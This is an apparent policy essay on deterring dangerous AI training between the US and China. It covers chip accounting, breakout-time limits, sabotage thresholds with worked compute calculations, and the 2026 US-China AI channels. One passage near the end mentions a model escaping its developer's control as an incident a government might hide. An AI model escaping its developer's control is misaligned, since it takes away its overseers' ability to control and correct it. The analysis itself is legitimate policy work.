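Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of AI doesn't give two governments a deal they can both accept. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved America's lead as containment. Friedman notes that the plan's authors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening, and about a 48% chance that it would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

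Friedman also doubts that the chip accounting can work without trust. Each country would have to believe the other's first declaration of its chips, and a false declaration could keep chips out of every later inspection. This objection is hard to answer while outside estimates of China's total vary so widely. Plan A would go from prototypes to near-total accounting in about three years, although by its authors' own assessment, much of the core work hasn't started or isn't on track. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take only one or two years.

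The plan would put some American data centres in Mongolia and some Chinese ones in Canada, so that either country could destroy the other's if the deal broke down. Friedman thinks this arrangement might tempt a government to seize or attack the other's data centres during a false alarm. A threat that relied on the rival's data centres being easy to destroy would carry the same risk.

### Trading models against chips

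The September 2026 proposal that borrows from the 2015 Iran deal would base its limits on time, so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Dangerous AI here means AI that could do all AI research by itself or help someone carry out a biological attack. The author wants a margin of at least one year, but asks for two to three because the estimate could be badly wrong.

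The margin depends on how capable the best permitted model is and how many chips one organisation may hold. A better model leaves less work and speeds up the research, so the chip limit has to be lower. For example, the proposal suggests that permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with some number of chips might give the same breakout time as permitting Anthropic's Fable 5.0 with twice as many. If someone released a powerful open model, the authorities would lower the chip limit for everyone.

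This closes the gap that existing models leave in a limit on chips alone, but nobody has measured the exchange rate between models and chips. The author believes fully automated AI research is one or two years away, so a margin of two to three years would require deleting some of the best existing models, probably including GPT-6. A foreign government could not confirm that its rival had deleted every copy.

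### What carries over to a threat without a treaty

| Design | What needs the rival's consent | What a government could use alone |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Approving runs, inspecting clusters, restricting research | A limit in FLOP that applies before a run starts |
| Plan A | Auditing data centres, tracking new chips | An estimate of how many hidden chips it can tolerate |
| Breakout-time proposal | Deleting models, capping each organisation's chips | Choosing limits by working backwards from the time it needs |

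Without inspectors, intelligence agencies would have to count a rival's compute. The American think tank IFP recommends that US agencies learn where foreign competitors keep large quantities of compute and how they use it, much as they already track nuclear material. It suggests using intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain. IFP wants this partly to support future agreements, since inspectors can't check a data centre that nobody has reported. A government relying on threats would need the same information more urgently, because it would have no other way to get it.

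### A vague line or a precise one

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work without a precise line. They cite cyber deterrence, discussed earlier, and the law, which often uses deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable" and still constrains what people do. They consider tax law, one of the few areas that avoid such terms, particularly fragile. They accept that a line can be too vague, and say that a rival would learn almost nothing from a threat to sabotage "AGI". They would start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks. If the talks failed, a first, mild act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

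The legal comparison is limited because a court eventually decides what was reasonable, and both sides usually obey. When two governments disagree about whether a training run was reasonable, nobody can settle the dispute. Sabotage is also a poor way to explain a rule if the victim can't tell who did it or why.

MIRI holds that deterrence needs a line that the government can monitor and communicate clearly, and Wildeford and Delaney say a clear red line is one reason nuclear deterrence works. MIRI's example of Taiwan helps explain the disagreement. American policy there is ambiguous mostly about how the United States would respond. The implicit line, a large-scale Chinese attack, would be obvious to both sides. With AI, both the line and the response would be unclear.

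A government could reasonably publish a general principle and explain its thresholds to the rival in private. It could then adjust them without publicly backing down, and would be under less pressure to attack merely because the rival had crossed one. It still needs an exact number for its own use, or each small increase will look too minor to act on.

### Working out which trigger can carry the threat

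The government can start with its own response time when choosing the number. Suppose it needs 60 days to detect a run, 30 to confirm the finding, 30 to decide what to do, and 60 to try covert sabotage and see whether it works, for a total of 180 days.

Next, the government picks the size of run it fears and calculates how many chips could go unaccounted for without allowing the rival to finish sooner. The breakout formula gives the answer, with preparation time left out because the rival could prepare in secret. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation:

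10²⁷ / (180 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 160,000 H100e

The table repeats this for other cases. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve every figure.

| Response time | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 960,000 | 9.6 million | 96 million |
| 90 days | 320,000 | 3.2 million | 32 million |
| **180 days** | **160,000** | **1.6 million** | **16 million** |
| 365 days | 79,000 | 790,000 | 7.9 million |

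The government then compares this allowance with the error in its count. For China, 160,000 H100e is about 6% of ChinaTalk's median estimate of 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's high estimate is 2 million above that median, so the count could be off by twelve times the allowance. Chinese planners watching the United States would have to account for about 99.5% of some 35 million H100e. Even the 98.5% that Plan A aims for with American help would not be enough.

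For a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, the allowance rises to 1.6 million H100e. That is close to the counting error, which is 2 million, or 1.2 million if the errors in ChinaTalk's four categories were independent. For 10²⁹ FLOP, the allowance is several times China's whole stock, so the error hardly matters.

An analyst can know where a cluster is and still not notice when it is switched to a forbidden run. A government without inspectors should therefore treat a cluster as accounted for only if it has a source who would report the switch. By that standard, most of China's chips are probably unaccounted for. All 2.8 million H100e together could in theory finish a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 103 days, well within the 180-day response time.

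If the allowance is clearly larger than the number of chips the government can't account for, growth in the stock gives enough warning to justify a serious threat. If the allowance is smaller, a change in the count should lead only to questions and more intelligence work, and the threat has to depend on evidence of a training run. If the government is also unlikely to detect a run in time, neither trigger can support the threat. The government would then do better to shorten its response time, seek inspections or make itself less vulnerable to what the rival might build.

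The result soon goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, the allowance for today's 10²⁸ FLOP run will shrink from 1.6 million H100e to about 540,000 within a year. MIRI thinks recent progress has been much faster than threefold, and IFP says the rate may be at least tenfold, which would cut the allowance to 160,000 or less. The rival's stock would also keep growing, and the error in counting it would probably grow too.

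### An illustration of a graded scheme

The scheme below uses invented thresholds to illustrate how a government might combine the two triggers. It assumes that the government fears a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP and needs 180 days to respond.

| What the government sees | Response | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stock growth:** the rival gains 500,000 H100e in six months beyond what its known sites and customers explain | Private questions and more intelligence work | Evidence that customers are using the chips |
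| **Concentration:** 800,000 H100e in one cluster or at linked sites, enough for the run in about a year | A private warning that names the site and the run it could host | Advance notice of large runs, or access for inspectors |
| **Run:** two independent sources report the start of a run with a planned size of at least 10²⁸ FLOP | A threat of sabotage, starting with covert methods | A pause, or good evidence that the model is harmless |

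If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong entered mainland China without a clear purpose, they would prompt questions. The stockpile for a cloud service in Arnold's example would also prompt only questions, as long as the customers appeared.

The warning comes at 800,000 H100e because 1.6 million would already be enough to finish the run within the response time. The largest data centres have been doubling their computing power every seven months, so the two governments might have about that long to talk.

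A Chinese government using the same numbers would already have a reason to warn the United States. Colossus 2, with 1,475,000 H100e, could finish the run in 196 days. But three companies share the campus and much of its work is commercial, so a warning about it could easily seem like a demand to stop ordinary business. China would have to tolerate larger clusters, respond faster or get better information about what the campus was being used for.

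The scheme would still miss AI research automated with an existing model and a training run on hidden chips. Covert sabotage may also not be enough at the last stage. MIRI reports that players in two tabletop exercises about AI races commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both sides but did not stop them.

### What the US-China channels could carry

Private questions and warnings need someone to receive them. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

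US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November, shortly before another summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries would share methods of testing AI models in a new dialogue and could use the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plans include no commitment to slow AI development.

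The dialogue seems well suited to questions about growth in the stock, because these can wait for a scheduled meeting. It could also work on a common way to count chips and runs, which testing experts from both countries would be qualified to discuss. IFP suggests the two governments use the dialogue to compare verification technologies and decide whether they would prefer to audit each other or rely on a third party. Friedman supports similar modest steps, including reciprocal notifications and limited access to declared civilian clusters.

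Advance notice of large runs would probably be the most useful addition. If a Chinese company planned to use 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train a video model, Beijing could tell Washington the purpose, size and dates of the run before an American analyst noticed the cluster. The notice might be false, but intelligence agencies would have specific claims to check. The rival would also learn which site to attack and when, so neither country is likely to give notice without some assurance in return.

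The incident channel is less suitable for warnings. Bessent described it as a way for a government to report trouble with its own models, and a rival's cluster that is working as intended isn't that kind of incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. A warning about possible sabotage would have to reach someone who could order a run to pause, and that might be easier through the military crisis line.

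Keeping threats out of the incident channel would also encourage governments to report incidents. A government that reports a model escaping from its developer's control reveals that the model exists and is dangerous. If it expects its rival to treat the report as grounds for sabotage, it will probably not report the escape.

Either channel could stop working when relations worsen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published just after the Shenzhen summit, cites analysts who expect new American restrictions on AI chips to test the détente. Washington may see such restrictions as a peaceful way to limit China's compute stock, but they could make Beijing less willing to answer questions about it.
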